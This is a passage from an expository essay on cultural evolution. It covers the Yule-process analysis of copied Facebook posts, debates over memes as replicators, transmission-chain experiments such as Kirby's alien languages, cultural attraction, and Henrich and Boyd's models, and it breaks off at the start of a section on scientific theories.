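The health-care family's mutation rate was 11%, so 89% of copies were exact, which is high fidelity for culture but very low by genetic standards. At this rate, a post would have about a 31% chance of remaining unchanged after ten successive copyings. Single phrases lasted better than whole posts, much as short stretches of DNA last better than long ones. On average, a four-word sequence from the middle of a family's most popular version also appeared in 70% of the family's other versions. This fell to 59% for the first four words and 50% for the last four, probably because people missed the edges when they selected the text or added their own words there.

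### A model with no better or worse versions

A few versions had enormous numbers of copies and most had hardly any. Adamic and colleagues explain this with the Yule process, which the statistician Udny Yule published in 1925 to explain why some genera contain so many more species than others. The process starts with one version of a post. Every existing post is equally likely to be copied next. With probability μ, the mutation rate, the new copy differs from its parent and starts a new version. Otherwise it is another copy of the parent's version.

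All versions are copied at the same average rate in this model, but older versions have had more time to multiply. Suppose each post produces one copy per unit of time on average. The total number of posts then grows as e^t, where t is time. A single version grows only as e^((1 − μ)t), because a fraction μ of its copies become new versions. New versions appear in proportion to the total number of posts, so only a fraction e^(−a) of versions are older than age a. A version of that age has roughly y = e^((1 − μ)a) copies. The share of versions with at least y copies therefore falls roughly as y^(−1/(1 − μ)).

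The exact long-run shares for three mutation rates are:

| Copies of a version | μ close to 0 | μ = 11% | μ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | 10% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| At least 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| At least 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.045% | 0.0002% |

When mutation is rare, the number of versions with exactly y copies should fall approximately as 1/y². The fitted exponents for the 123 largest families averaged 2.01, close to the predicted 2, and all but two of these families fitted such a curve.

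Other processes can produce the same curve, so the researchers ran another test. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if all versions are equally common and 1 if there is only one version. For a low mutation rate μ, the Yule process predicts a Gini coefficient of (1 − μ)/(1 + μ), or about 0.80 for the health-care posts. Among 876 families where at least 90% of posts followed a friend's post, those with higher mutation rates had lower Gini coefficients, with a correlation of −0.97. The correlation was only −0.60 in families where more of the copying seems to have happened elsewhere and the researchers couldn't measure mutation as accurately.

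In one of the few families that didn't fit, users copied the text and added their place of birth. These additions gave the family a very high mutation rate, but people from the same big city kept producing identical posts without copying each other. Identical wording is therefore weak evidence of common descent when many people could write the same thing independently.

The model's good fit is slightly awkward for memetics. It supports the idea that posts were copied with occasional changes, but the model assumes that those changes don't affect a post's success. Adamic and colleagues conclude that most of the changes were neutral. The version with 470,000 copies may have spread so widely only because it appeared early and was lucky.

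### Changes that seem to have helped

There was some evidence of selection too. The researchers compared versions that contained a particular phrase with other versions in the same family. Versions with "see how many people" had 2.85 times as many copies on average, and those with "paste if you agree" had 2.84 times as many. Slightly shorter versions also did better, and versions with spelling mistakes did a little worse. Versions that included stray text from Facebook's page, such as "comment like unlike", had a quarter as many copies as versions without it.

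These comparisons don't show that the phrases caused the success. In the Yule process older versions have more copies, so a phrase from the original wording will tend to appear in popular versions even if it influences nobody. Copying accidents always start late, which would make them look worse than they are. A ratio of averages can't separate the effects of age from those of wording.

The evidence is a bit better for a form of dare, such as "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who are kind will". Versions with this dare averaged 10.98 copies, compared with 7.05 overall. Where somebody added the dare to a post already in circulation, a head start can't explain the dare's success. It appeared in 144 families, and in 102 of them the person who introduced it had already used it in another family or had a friend who had. Adamic and colleagues compare this movement between families to bacteria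 picking up useful genes from unrelated neighbours. Whole posts occasionally merged too. Somebody combined an anti-bullying message with one about a sick child, and users made more than 10,000 exact copies of the combination.

The dare is probably the closest example in the data to a selfish meme. It contains no useful information and makes people feel that refusing to copy it would reflect badly on them. Still, users may have enjoyed taking part, and the researchers didn't measure whether copying a post benefited anyone.

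Content also affected who passed a version on. Adamic and colleagues scored users' politics from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative), using the affiliations some users listed in their profiles. Users who posted the health-care version averaged −0.87. Those who posted a joke version, in which no one should be without a beer because they cannot afford one, averaged 0.22, and those who posted a version blaming government taxes and spending averaged 0.97. These differences are persuasive evidence that wording mattered, because an early start wouldn't make a version popular with conservatives in particular.

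But the conservative versions were deliberate. Someone presumably rewrote the message to say the opposite, knowing who would like it. Adamic and colleagues call this a critical difference from biology, where genetic mutations are not aimed at an audience.

The versions competed for users in the sense that someone who posted one rarely posted another. Only about 4% of posts in this family came from someone who had already posted in it. Yet 93% of the people who posted a version unrelated to health care had a friend who had posted a health-care version. People need to know the original to understand a parody, so the spread of the original helped the parodies spread too.

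### An unusually easy case

Posts copied on Facebook are among the best cases for memes as replicators. Text consists of separate characters, and a computer copies them exactly unless the user changes them. Each post usually has one obvious source, and Facebook recorded who posted what and when. The researchers also selected posts that included a request to copy them and had already spread widely, so the results can't show how typical such posts are of culture, or even of Facebook.

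Their method also assumed some of what a memeticist would want to find. They assigned every post a single parent, so the data can't show how often someone was persuaded by seeing the message from three friends. They chose the post with the closest wording as the parent, which makes copying look as faithful as possible. The records show what people posted, but not what they believed. Someone can paste a political slogan to please a friend, or be convinced by it and post nothing.

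*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) points out that copying and pasting no longer makes sense where users can share a post instead. Sharing copies a post perfectly, but it also removes the small changes that made the copied posts evolve. The paper also objects that Adamic and colleagues considered the Yule process only at extreme mutation rates. This is true of their formulas, but their simulations covered the whole range.

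Dawkins's modest point that cultural replicators exist therefore holds. They form lineages, and there is some selection among them. The objections to memetics are mostly about whether the rest of culture works at all like this.

### Where one idea stops and another starts

The anthropologist Adam Kuper objects that culture doesn't come in particles as genes do, because an idea about God belongs with the other ideas in its religion. Maurice Bloch, also an anthropologist, doubts that even the things that look like units at first really are units. If a tune is a meme, it isn't clear whether half the tune is one too. Pythagoras's theorem contains the ideas of a triangle and an angle, and the Sikh rule against shaving means little outside Sikhism.

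Genes depend on their context too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael O'Brien and colleagues have argued that a mature view of genes restores the parallel with memes, since the same DNA sequence can have different effects in different organisms. Sober makes the same point with sickle-cell anaemia, whose frequency nobody can understand without considering malaria. This answers Kuper's worry about connections but not Bloch's about boundaries, because a sickle-cell variant is still a separate stretch of DNA even though its effects depend on context.

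Gil-White answers the question of boundaries well by pointing out that genes don't have fixed ones either, as the t haplotype shows. For Gil-White, a unit is whatever size selection favours. Most people who know Beethoven's Fifth Symphony remember only the opening theme. Orchestras play the whole symphony because people also believe that it deserves a performance and that pieces should be played from beginning to end. The theme and these two beliefs are three different memes, and each can succeed or fail separately. For example, *The Macarena*, a dance hit of the 1990s, stuck in the heads of people who never wanted to hear it again.

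He deals with competition in a similar way. Two variants of a gene compete for one place on a chromosome. Ideas have no such place in the brain, but ways of serving in tennis still compete to be used, wherever the brain stores them, because a player has to start each point with some kind of serve.

This seems enough to show that vague boundaries don't rule out memes as replicators. But the parallel with genes is weaker than Gil-White suggests, because biologists can measure how often recombination breaks a given stretch of DNA. For ideas, we would need similar evidence about which parts people pass on together. The Facebook posts provide some, since phrases moved between families of posts while the rest of the text did not. Where one family ended and another began, though, depended on the similarity threshold the researchers chose.

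The historian Joseph Fracchia and the geneticist Richard Lewontin press this point in *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999). They complain that no theory of cultural evolution has given the elementary properties of its units. A biologist can count the copies of a gene in a population, and copies of a Facebook post are easy to count, but it is unclear what one would count for monotheism. If one counts believers, then each believer's death removes a copy, and the theory needs rules for how new people come to believe.

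### Beliefs with many sources

A new copy of a gene has one parent copy, but people often come to believe in God because their parents, their neighbours and a preacher all do, and the belief need not come from any one of them. The philosopher William Wimsatt adds that the number of sources varies. One person may convert after hearing one charismatic evangelist, and another after years in a religious town. Beliefs are therefore unlikely to follow anything like the regular laws of inheritance that Gregor Mendel found in peas.

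Fracchia and Lewontin go further and doubt that "transmission" is the right word, because people acquire a culture by constant immersion in it, including its smells, postures and the look of its buildings. They also note that models of cultural transmission give very different results under different rules, and that there is no firm basis for choosing among them.

The spread of a belief can depend heavily on how many believers it takes to convert someone. Suppose everyone meets five people chosen at random. If hearing the belief from one believer is enough, then 41% of people convert when a tenth of the population believes, and 4.9% when a hundredth does. If it takes two believers, the figures are 8.1% and 0.1%. A belief that needs two sources can spread reasonably well once it is common but has almost no chance while it is rare, so its fitness depends on how common it already is.

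Defenders of cultural evolution can reply that selection doesn't require single parents, and that neither the Price equation nor dual-inheritance models assume them. This is a good reply, but it supports cultural selection rather than the claim that memes are replicators. On Godfrey-Smith's definition, one thing replicates another only if the earlier thing is responsible for the likeness between them. If a person adopts a belief that five neighbours share, and any two of them would have been enough to convert him, it is hard to say that his belief replicates any one neighbour's.

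Dennett and the philosopher Rosa Cao suggest a more limited defence, in which we accept that much of culture isn't memes and ask whether the parts that are behave differently. The example of the five meetings suggests that they do, since an idea that needs only one source can spread from a single person. Memes may therefore be more useful for studying a rumour or a chain letter than for studying religion.

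### Whether memes explain anything

Even if there are plenty of memes, it may be unhelpful to say that the fitter ones spread. Sober argues that models of cultural evolution describe what happens when an idea is attractive, not why it is attractive. Given that Italian women found small families attractive and learned from one another, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman can show how the preference would spread. But they can't explain why educated women began to prefer small families in the first place, which is what a historian wants to know. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the worry about memetics as "cosmetic re-packaging", in which a familiar story about what people like is retold as a story about what memes do.

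Inconsistent definitions of "replicator" make this worse. Gil-White complains that Dawkins first argued that evolution needs replicators, meaning things that produce near-perfect copies, but that Dennett and Blackmore then used the word for anything that evolves, however loosely people copy it. By that looser definition, it is trivially true that culture consists of replicators.

Fracchia and Lewontin's best example is English replacing German and French as the language of international science. They don't see how anyone could explain this without mentioning the Nazi persecution of Jews, industrial output and military power in the Cold War. English didn't spread because its grammar was more appealing. They think that treating a society as just a population of individuals hides the unequal power that decides many such outcomes.

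A memeticist could count war and persecution as the environment in which languages compete. Biologists do the same with droughts and mosquitoes, and population genetics also relies on other research to explain why a variant is fitter. In *Culture does evolve*, a reply to Fracchia and Lewontin, the sociologist W. G. Runciman argued that evolutionary theory has already shown that general principles and particular histories are compatible, for cultures as well as for species. That is true, but in the case of English nearly all of the explanation comes from the history. A biologist who learns that malaria favours people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant can calculate how common the variant should become, but nobody has a comparable calculation for English.

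Richerson and Boyd answer Sober differently. They say he assumes that "we are all good intuitive population thinkers", when people often misjudge the combined effect of many individual choices. Sober had already agreed that social scientists should study the models if their intuitions turn out to be bad.

The Facebook posts suggest that such intuitions can be bad. The Yule process produces differences as large as 470,000 copies of one wording and ten of a nearly identical one, even when both are equally appealing. Most people who saw those counts would look for whatever made the first wording so appealing. The Yule process explains the difference rather than restating anyone's choices, but the explanation comes from counting copies and mutations and doesn't require selfish memes.

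The selfish version of the theory works better for dares and chain letters, where it at least gives researchers a reason to look for features that get a text copied instead of features that readers value. But they still need psychology to explain why a dare works, such as guilt or the wish to look like a good person.

### What became of memetics

The online *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005. Memeticists spent much of that time arguing about where memes are. Some said that memes are information in brains, which they could not observe. Others said that memes are behaviour and objects, which researchers can count. At a symposium in 1998, the participants passed a motion calling for an end to debates about definitions.

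The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its 2023 revision, says that memetics never became well established among scientists, although it credits the archaeologist Stephen Shennan with significant work from the meme's point of view. Most researchers on cultural evolution instead model how people learn, and few think cultural replicators are widespread. This wider field has also had limited influence. In *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), Nettle wrote that after about forty years the journals of sociology, politics and history were still not full of calculations of cultural fitness.

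The word "meme" became much more widely used than the theory behind it. People now use it mainly for jokes and captioned pictures online, and researchers who study these often make little use of Dawkins's account of replicators. Adamic and colleagues did use his account, nine years after the journal closed, but they came from information science and worked at places such as Facebook and a genome institute.

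## Invented languages and retold stories: cultural change without faithful copying

When Facebook users pasted a status update, a computer copied it, and 89% of the copies in the health-care family were exact. But a folk tale or a recipe has to pass through somebody's memory, and people forget parts of it, misunderstand others and fill the gaps with whatever seems likely. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that selection can't be the main explanation for most culture, because it needs mutation rates far lower than human learning can achieve.

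Even at the Facebook rate, a version of a post loses 11% of its copies to mutation, so it needs about 12% more copies than average to keep its share. A story that half of its tellers change would need twice as many as average. Yet many traditions are very stable. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) mentions children's games that have outlasted many generations of players, and the Acheulean hand-axe, a stone tool that kept its basic form for hundreds of thousands of years. Either people copy better than they seem to, or something other than faithful copying keeps these traditions stable.

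Psychologists study cultural change with transmission chains, which work like the game of telephone. The first participant learns something and reproduces it from memory, the second learns from that version, and so on. Frederic Bartlett reported the first such experiments in 1932. Within a few steps the result often has little in common with the original, but the changes tend to go in particular directions.

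### An alien language

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) asked university students to learn an "alien" language of written words for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, with an arrow showing horizontal, bouncing or spiralling movement. The researchers made the first 27 words by joining two to four syllables at random. Each student studied 14 of the pictures with their words and then had to type a word for each of the 27. Those answers became the language for the next student, who saw a new random selection of 14.

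The students didn't know they were learning from one another, and many didn't notice that the test included new pictures. They were trying to reproduce the language, not to improve it.

The researchers measured error by counting the letters that had to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn a student's word into the previous student's word for the same picture. They scaled this from 0 for identical words to 1 for completely different ones. In four chains of ten students, the average error fell by 0.75 from start to end. Late in some chains, students got all 27 words right, including the 13 they had never seen.

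They could do this because the languages had fewer words, used systematically. By the eighth student in one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge", everything that spiralled was "poi", and bouncing things had one word for each shape. Colour distinctions eventually disappeared from all four chains, and one participant remarked afterwards that "color is not important to these aliens".

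A second experiment prevented this solution. Before training each student, the researchers looked for words that stood for more than one picture and kept only one of those pictures, chosen at random. Students therefore never saw evidence that a word had two meanings. The procedure was otherwise the same, again with four chains of ten.

| Student | Different words, first experiment (four chains) | Different words, second experiment (four chains) |
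|---|---|---|
| Starting language | 27, 27, 27, 27 | 27, 27, 27, 27 |
| 1st | 17, 17, 24, 23 | 23, 26, 11, 19 |
| 5th | 4, 6, 5, 11 | 21, 16, 17, 17 |
| 10th | 2, 4, 5, 4 | 16, 12, 12, 23 |

Errors still fell, by 0.43 on average, but for a different reason. In one chain the words came to have three parts, one each for colour, shape and movement, with a single exception ("renana" for a bouncing red circle). Linguists call this compositionality, and all human languages have it. Students kept losing or reinterpreting some of the parts, but the three-part structure was there by the sixth student and lasted to the end of the chain.

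Both solutions work because a word or syllable used for many pictures is likely to reach the next student. Since 13 of the 27 pictures are missing from the training, a word that stands for one picture has a 48% chance of not appearing in it. For a word that stands for three pictures, such as all bouncing squares, the chance is 10%, and for nine pictures it is about one in 6,500. In the first experiment, words with narrow meanings therefore tended to vanish and words with broad meanings took over. In the second, a broad word reached the next student with only one of its meanings. But if every word for a blue thing contains the same syllable, that syllable appears in nine of the 27 words, and the next student is almost certain to see it even though nearly half of the words are missing from the training.

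Kirby and colleagues conclude that culture can produce the appearance of design without a designer. The students already spoke languages with compositional words, which may have helped, but if they had simply imposed the habits of their own language, both experiments should have produced the same kind of structure. This argument is fair, but it shows only that their native language wasn't the whole cause. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* (2017), Cornish, Dale and colleagues later found language-like patterns in chains of people who only had to recall meaningless sequences and had nobody to communicate with. Limits on memory seem to account for much of the effect.

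The first experiment also shows how narrow "design" can be. A language with two words for 27 pictures is very easy to learn but almost useless for telling anyone which picture you mean. The later languages stayed expressive only because of the researchers' filter, a rough substitute for the need to communicate.

### Cultural attraction

Sperber argues that traditions stay stable because people rebuild what they learn in similar ways, rather than copying it. Different versions of a story or a word therefore tend to converge on certain forms, called attractors, and to return to them after someone makes a mistake. He calls this process cultural attraction.

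Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, give the example of a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. Students who spell it correctly in their notes have restored the word without copying the correct spelling from the lecturer. A child who learns the word "dog" can imitate its sound, but has to work out its meaning from a few examples. Children also agree on what counts as a typical red, even if they heard the word used for different shades, because human colour vision makes some reds stand out. Nothing comparable keeps the meaning of "crimson" stable, so people understand it in more varied ways.

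The causes of attraction need not be universal features of the mind. Fishermen converge on similar hooks because they are catching the same fish. Borrowed words drift towards the sounds of their new language, and Claidière and colleagues use the Latin word "data" as an example, with invented numbers. Each time someone says the word, it leads to a certain number of later uses of each pronunciation:

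| | Later uses of "dah-ta" | Later uses of "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dah-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each use of "dah-ta" or "day-ta" leads to five more uses of the same pronunciation, so neither is better at reproducing itself. But people who hear "dah-ta" often say "day-ta", which fits English better, and the reverse is rare. Each "dah-ta" therefore also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dah-ta". If there are r uses of "dah-ta" for each "day-ta", the ratio at the next step is (5r + 0.1)/(4r + 5). The ratio stops changing when 4r² = 0.1, or r is about 0.16, so "day-ta" ends up with about 86% of uses even if it starts with only 0.1% of them.

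A single "dah-ta" leads to nine later uses of the word, in either pronunciation, compared with 5.1 for a "day-ta". If we count all of these as descendants in the Price equation, selection favours "dah-ta", and it is rare only because so many of its descendants are pronounced "day-ta".

This way of thinking keeps only part of the analogy with genes. Claidière and colleagues adapt a diagram by Godfrey-Smith to describe four nested kinds of explanation. The broadest is populational, and treats culture as a collection of fairly independent items whose types become more or less common. An explanation is also evolutionary if it explains current frequencies largely by earlier ones, as in the example of "data". It is selectional if the items vary, inherit their differences and reproduce at different rates, and replicative if they inherit by replication. The t haplotype fits all four. Memeticists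 think culture does too, while most models of cultural evolution assume only the first three. Claidière and colleagues think the first two apply to culture in general and the others only in some cases.

They also define attraction so broadly that selection becomes a special case of it. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, object that this definition covers almost any change with a direction, and so differs little from "cultural evolution". They use the word only for changes that people make to an item as they learn it or pass it on. This narrower meaning is more useful because it lets us ask whether attraction or selection explains a particular case.

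Naming an attractor doesn't explain anything by itself, as Claidière and colleagues acknowledge. The fact that a form is common isn't enough to show that it is an attractor. We need separate evidence that people change other versions into it.

### Why so many people have bled the sick

Miton, Claidière and Mercier (2015), in *Universal cognitive mechanisms explain the cultural success of bloodletting*, looked for evidence of this kind about bloodletting, which was one of the main treatments in Western medicine for centuries. It might have lasted because it worked, because prestigious ancient physicians recommended it, or because people find the idea easy to believe and remember.

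The researchers first searched anthropological records from around the world and found that many unrelated peoples practised bloodletting, for different complaints and by different methods. In a sample with one culture from each of 60 regions, 15 practised it. They can't all have learned it from Greek and Roman physicians, and the variety of complaints makes it unlikely that the treatment spread because it cured something.

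Then they ran transmission chains in the United States, where doctors no longer use bloodletting as a general remedy. Stories about bloodletting survived longer than stories about some other common therapies. In a third study, a story about an accidental cut could turn into one about bloodletting as people retold it.

The most persuasive experimental result is that retellings moved the healer's cut to a place near the pain, for instance the forehead for a headache, much more often than they moved it away. European doctors usually cut away from the pain, so if the American participants had been drawing on half-remembered medical history, they should have changed the stories in the opposite direction. In most cultures with good records, healers at least sometimes cut near the pain. The forms that did best in the experiments were also the most common worldwide, which provides an independent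 check on the idea of an attractor.

Remembering a story about bloodletting is still very different from agreeing to be bled. Attraction also doesn't explain why bloodletting declined. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis compared patients with pneumonia and found that bleeding did them little good, and most doctors gradually gave it up over the rest of the century. Human memory presumably hadn't changed, so attraction is probably a better explanation of why the idea keeps appearing than of how it fares against other treatments.

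### Stability with neither copying nor selection

Acerbi and colleagues used simulations to test whether attraction alone could keep a tradition stable. A tradition in their model consists of 100 items, each of which is a point in a square. The two coordinates might represent the length and width of an arrowhead. At each step 100 new items replace the old ones, and each new item takes one old item as its input. The simulations differed in how the model picked the input and how the new item departed from it:

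| Condition | Input | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying with errors | Any old item, at random | Limited, in a random direction | Stable for a while, but drifts over time |
| Selection | Two random items, of which the one nearer the centre serves | Limited, in a random direction | Settles around the centre |
| Convergent transformation | Any old item, at random | Often large, usually towards the centre | Settles at the centre |

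In the third condition, the size of the change is a random number between zero and twice the input's distance from the centre. If an input is 0.8 from the centre and the change points straight at the centre, the new item lands somewhere between the input and a point 0.8 beyond the centre. On average, it is 0.4 from the centre. The direction is usually somewhat off, by up to about 57 degrees in two thirds of cases, so some new items end up further out than their inputs. The population still gathers at the centre and stays there.

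In the first condition, even very accurate copying didn't keep the tradition stable, because small errors added up and nothing corrected them. Accurate copying produced long-term stability only when combined with selection, whereas convergent transformation produced it without either.

It is less clear that this model works without copying. Changes shrink as an item approaches the centre, so by the end the new items are almost identical to their inputs. Acerbi and colleagues reply that copying works the same way whatever the content and makes random errors, while these changes depend on the item and have a direction. This difference is real, but it concerns how the resemblance arises. They show that a tradition can become stable without any mechanism for copying everything accurately, but not that stable traditions contain no accurate copies.

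Another version of the model mixed random errors with convergent changes. An item's chance of a convergent change was 1 − d^α, where d is its distance from the centre on a scale from 0 to 1 and α sets how common such changes are. With α at 0.1, the chance was only 7% for an item halfway out and 37% for one a hundredth of the way out. The population settled at the centre. Convergent changes were more common when copying errors were smaller, because items that reached the centre then tended to stay near it, where such changes were more likely. Faithful copying and attraction can therefore reinforce each other, although attraction determines where the tradition ends up.

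### Songs, chains and selection

These models show what attraction could do, but not how often it is responsible for cultural change. Observing a trend isn't enough to tell, because Nettle's simulated songs got simpler along nearly the same curve whether selection favoured simple songs, favoured elaborate ones or was absent.

Every participant in a transmission chain learns from one person and teaches one person, so everyone has the same fitness and the covariance between fitness and any trait has to be zero. Nettle argues that if chains still produce grammar, musical rhythm and other features of real cultures, it is unclear how much selection is needed to explain those features elsewhere.

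His essay *What is cultural evolution like?* applies this to the fact that the most common words are usually short. Darwin quoted with approval the linguist Max Müller's view that shorter and easier words win a struggle for life. This might be selection, if children who hear both a long and a short form adopt the short one. But speakers also shorten words they use a lot, even if they have never heard anyone else do so, and this would make common words short without any competition between forms. By contrast, *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes language change as easy and useful variants replacing worse ones, which sounds like Müller's struggle.

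Chains show that design-like change doesn't require selection among people, but they can't be used to measure how strong such selection is in real life, because their layout excludes it. Nettle's conclusion also depends on treating the participants as the individuals in the Price equation. Each student in Kirby and colleagues' chains had one successor, but some words were more successful than others. In the first experiment, a word for nine pictures was far more likely to reach the next student than a word for one picture, and it spread to pictures whose own words had dropped out. If we count words instead of students, that looks like selection for broad meanings.

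Acerbi and Mesoudi describe the same ambiguity in an experiment where people passed on a set of stories. Stories about social relationships mostly survived intact, while the others nearly disappeared. If the unit is a person's whole repertoire, people transformed it, because each participant passed on a different set from the one they had received. If the unit is a single story, the stories hardly changed, and selection favored some over others. Either unit is a valid choice, but anyone who claims that selection is absent should specify which one they mean.

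### Henrich and Boyd's reply

Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd accepted that people often copy badly, but argued that this does not prevent cultural adaptation. In their view, a population can preserve information even when individuals copy it inaccurately, if learners draw on other people in the right way.

Averaging is one way to limit the effect of copying errors. Suppose that learners try to match the length of an arrowhead, and that their errors are random, with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. If each learner copies one person, the errors accumulate, and a population that started out uniform has a spread of about 45 millimetres after 20 generations. If each learner instead aims for the average of five people's arrowheads, with the same copying error, the spread settles at about 11 millimetres. In a large population, the average length hardly changes in either case.

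Conformist learning, which means copying common behaviour disproportionately often, does something similar for practices that people either have or don't have. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, illustrates it with tourists who choose a restaurant by how many guests it has. If they copy a random guest, several restaurants take turns as the most popular. In his formula for conformity, the chance of choosing a restaurant is proportional to (n + 1)^α, where n is the number of guests and α is greater than 1. With α = 2, a newcomer chooses a restaurant with 20 guests over one with 10 about 78% of the time, compared with 66% under proportional copying (α = 1).

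Suppose everyone starts with a good way of tying a knot, but one in five learners who try to copy it end up with an alternative, and one in five who try to copy the alternative end up with the good knot. If each learner copies one random person, the share of people using the good knot falls to 80%, then 68%, and eventually 50%, where no trace of the original majority remains. If each learner looks at five people and tries to copy the majority, the share settles at 71%, so the tradition survives even though individuals copy just as inaccurately.

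This works only because learners make errors in both directions. If the good knot is hard and the alternative easy, so a fifth of those who try the good one fail and nobody discovers it by accident, the same conformist learners lose it almost completely within 12 generations. Conformity and averaging can cancel random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people make in the same direction, which are the kind Sperber's theory is about. Conformity preserves bad habits as well as good ones, so something else must first make the good knot common.

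Strong selection can overcome copying mistakes that tend to lower skill. Suppose everyone in a village learns basket-making from its best basket-maker, and they end up on average 10 points less skilled than she is, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If 100 people learn from her and their skills follow a bell curve, the best of them will be about 15 points better than she is, and the next generation can learn from that person. With only three learners, the best will be 1.5 points worse on average, and the skill will decline. Skills can therefore last or even improve despite poor copying, provided people can recognize the best of many results.

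Some experimental evidence supports learning from several people. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reviews a study of skills such as tying complex knots, in which each new generation could learn from either one person or five. The groups with five models did markedly better. The comparison can't separate averaging from picking the best model, since learners with five models could do either.

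Henrich and Boyd also built a model in which selection and attraction favour different beliefs, and Acerbi and Mesoudi explain it with the example of the moon. The two attractors are the ideas that the moon has intentions and that it is a big rock. People whose beliefs fall in between tend to move towards the closer one. If learners also have even a slight preference for teachers who lean towards the rock idea, everyone eventually believes that the moon is a rock, however strong the other attractor is. Henrich and Boyd concluded that selection decides the outcome, and that strong attractors help it by turning a continuous range of beliefs into two distinct variants.

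Nicolas Claidière and Sperber replied that this result depends on two assumptions. First, learners in the model prefer teachers who are near one of the attractors. Suppose instead that people admire light smokers, but those who take up smoking tend either to quit or to drift up to 25 cigarettes a day. Selection then favours light smoking, but the population ends up at the attractors. Second, nobody in the model ever leaves an attractor. If people sometimes do, the result depends on how strong selection and attraction are. This reply seems right, and if it is, we can't tell which force matters more without measuring them.

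### What evidence could separate them

The two camps now agree that traditions can last even though individuals copy poorly, and that selection and transformation can each produce change in a direction. Boyd and Richerson had already included transformation in their 1985 models as "guided variation", in which people improve what they have learned before passing it on. Acerbi and Mesoudi consider this identical to attraction in the narrow sense and think the camps differ only in focus. In a later paper, Acerbi and other colleagues disagree that the two are identical, because guided variation usually means improvement and attraction needn't improve anything. They also object that most formal models still assume copying and selection, so some disagreement remains about where to start.

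The most direct evidence would come from recording which versions people encountered, which one they took up, and how they changed it. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas did this with stories that contained more or less disgusting details. Disgusting details survived better when people retold stories along a chain, and the more disgusting stories also did better when people chose which stories to read and pass on unchanged. Selection may have favoured disgust more strongly than retelling did, because the less disgusting material disappeared entirely only in the experiment with choice, but the strength of selection in such a study depends on how much choice the researchers offer.

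Outside the laboratory such records are rare, so Acerbi and colleagues looked for signs visible across a whole population. They started their simulated traditions far from the centre. Under selection the items moved towards it in steps of roughly constant size, whereas under convergent transformation they jumped most of the way at first and then changed less and less. The alien languages fit the second pattern, with large errors early in the chains and small ones later. An early jump is therefore evidence of attraction, but small steps don't rule it out, because weak convergent changes can also produce them in the model.

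Population size can also help distinguish selection from convergent transformation. Larger populations reached the centre faster under selection because they contained more variants to choose from. Among the basket-makers, for example, the best of 100 learners is much better than the best of three. Size made no difference under convergent transformation. A related test would be to find a population in which everyone does the same thing. Selection can't change the practice until a second variant appears, whereas people who share a bias can all start to change it at once.

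Uniformity is harder to interpret, because both copying and attraction can produce it. Prehistoric arrowheads from Nevada come in a few standard types, while those from California vary much more. The archaeologists Robert Bettinger and Jelmer Eerkens suggested that hunters in Nevada copied whole designs from successful hunters, while hunters in California adjusted their arrowheads by trial and error. Later laboratory simulations with people confirmed that these two ways of learning can produce such patterns. But if trial and error had led all the Californian hunters to the same best shape, their arrowheads would have been uniform too.

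*A methodology for distinguishing copying and reconstruction in cultural transmission episodes* identifies a similar limitation in ordinary transmission chains, where the two accounts make overlapping predictions. The study therefore changed the context of the task. Someone who copies an action should repeat it as they saw it, while someone who reconstructs it should keep only what is relevant to the new situation.

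All these methods assume that we can tell who learned from whom, but sometimes that question has no answer. Nettle describes two people working on a theory. The first suggests an idea and the second writes a draft. The first reads it and realizes the idea needs revision, and the second changes it again after they discuss the problem by email. Each has influenced the other several times, so neither is the ancestor, and it is hard to say how many descendants either has.

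## Scientific theories: whether knowledge grows by variation and selection

Scientific theories seem well suited to an evolutionary account because several rival explanations often circulate at once and most of them disappear. Scientists also have to cite the work they use, whereas storytellers and basket-makers rarely record whom they learned from.

In a well-known case from Vienna, childbed fever in 1846 killed 11.4% of the women who gave birth in a ward where medical students trained, compared with 2.7% in a neighbouring ward where midwives trained. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis considered overcrowding, but the midwives' ward was more crowded. He wondered whether a priest who walked through the ward with a bell was frightening the women to death, but changing the priest's route made no difference. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy.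 Semmelweis guessed that students were carrying something from corpses to patients, and made them wash their hands in chlorinated lime. In 1848 the students' ward lost 1.27% of its patients, slightly less than the midwives' ward.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that all knowledge grows in roughly this way, by conjecture and refutation. Someone starts with a problem, proposes tentative theories and eliminates those that fail tests, which usually leaves a new problem. No number of observations can prove a general theory, but one contrary observation can refute it, so the theories we keep are those we haven't refuted. Popper compared this to natural selection, except that scientists can survive when their theories are eliminated. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell gave a more general version, arguing that anything that gains knowledge has to produce variants, select among them consistently,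 and keep the ones it selects. He called this "blind variation and selective retention", and applied it to vision and trial-and-error learning as well as to science.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin extended the idea to whole disciplines in 1972. Bradie (1991), in *The Evolution of Scientific Lineages*, describes Toulmin's view as a two-step process. At each stage a science contains a pool of competing ideas, and selection determines which survive. Philosophers call such accounts evolutionary epistemology. Bradie points out that the same name covers attempts to explain how natural selection produced the brains and senses we learn with. Such an explanation could be correct even if theories don't evolve.

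### Rival schools of classification

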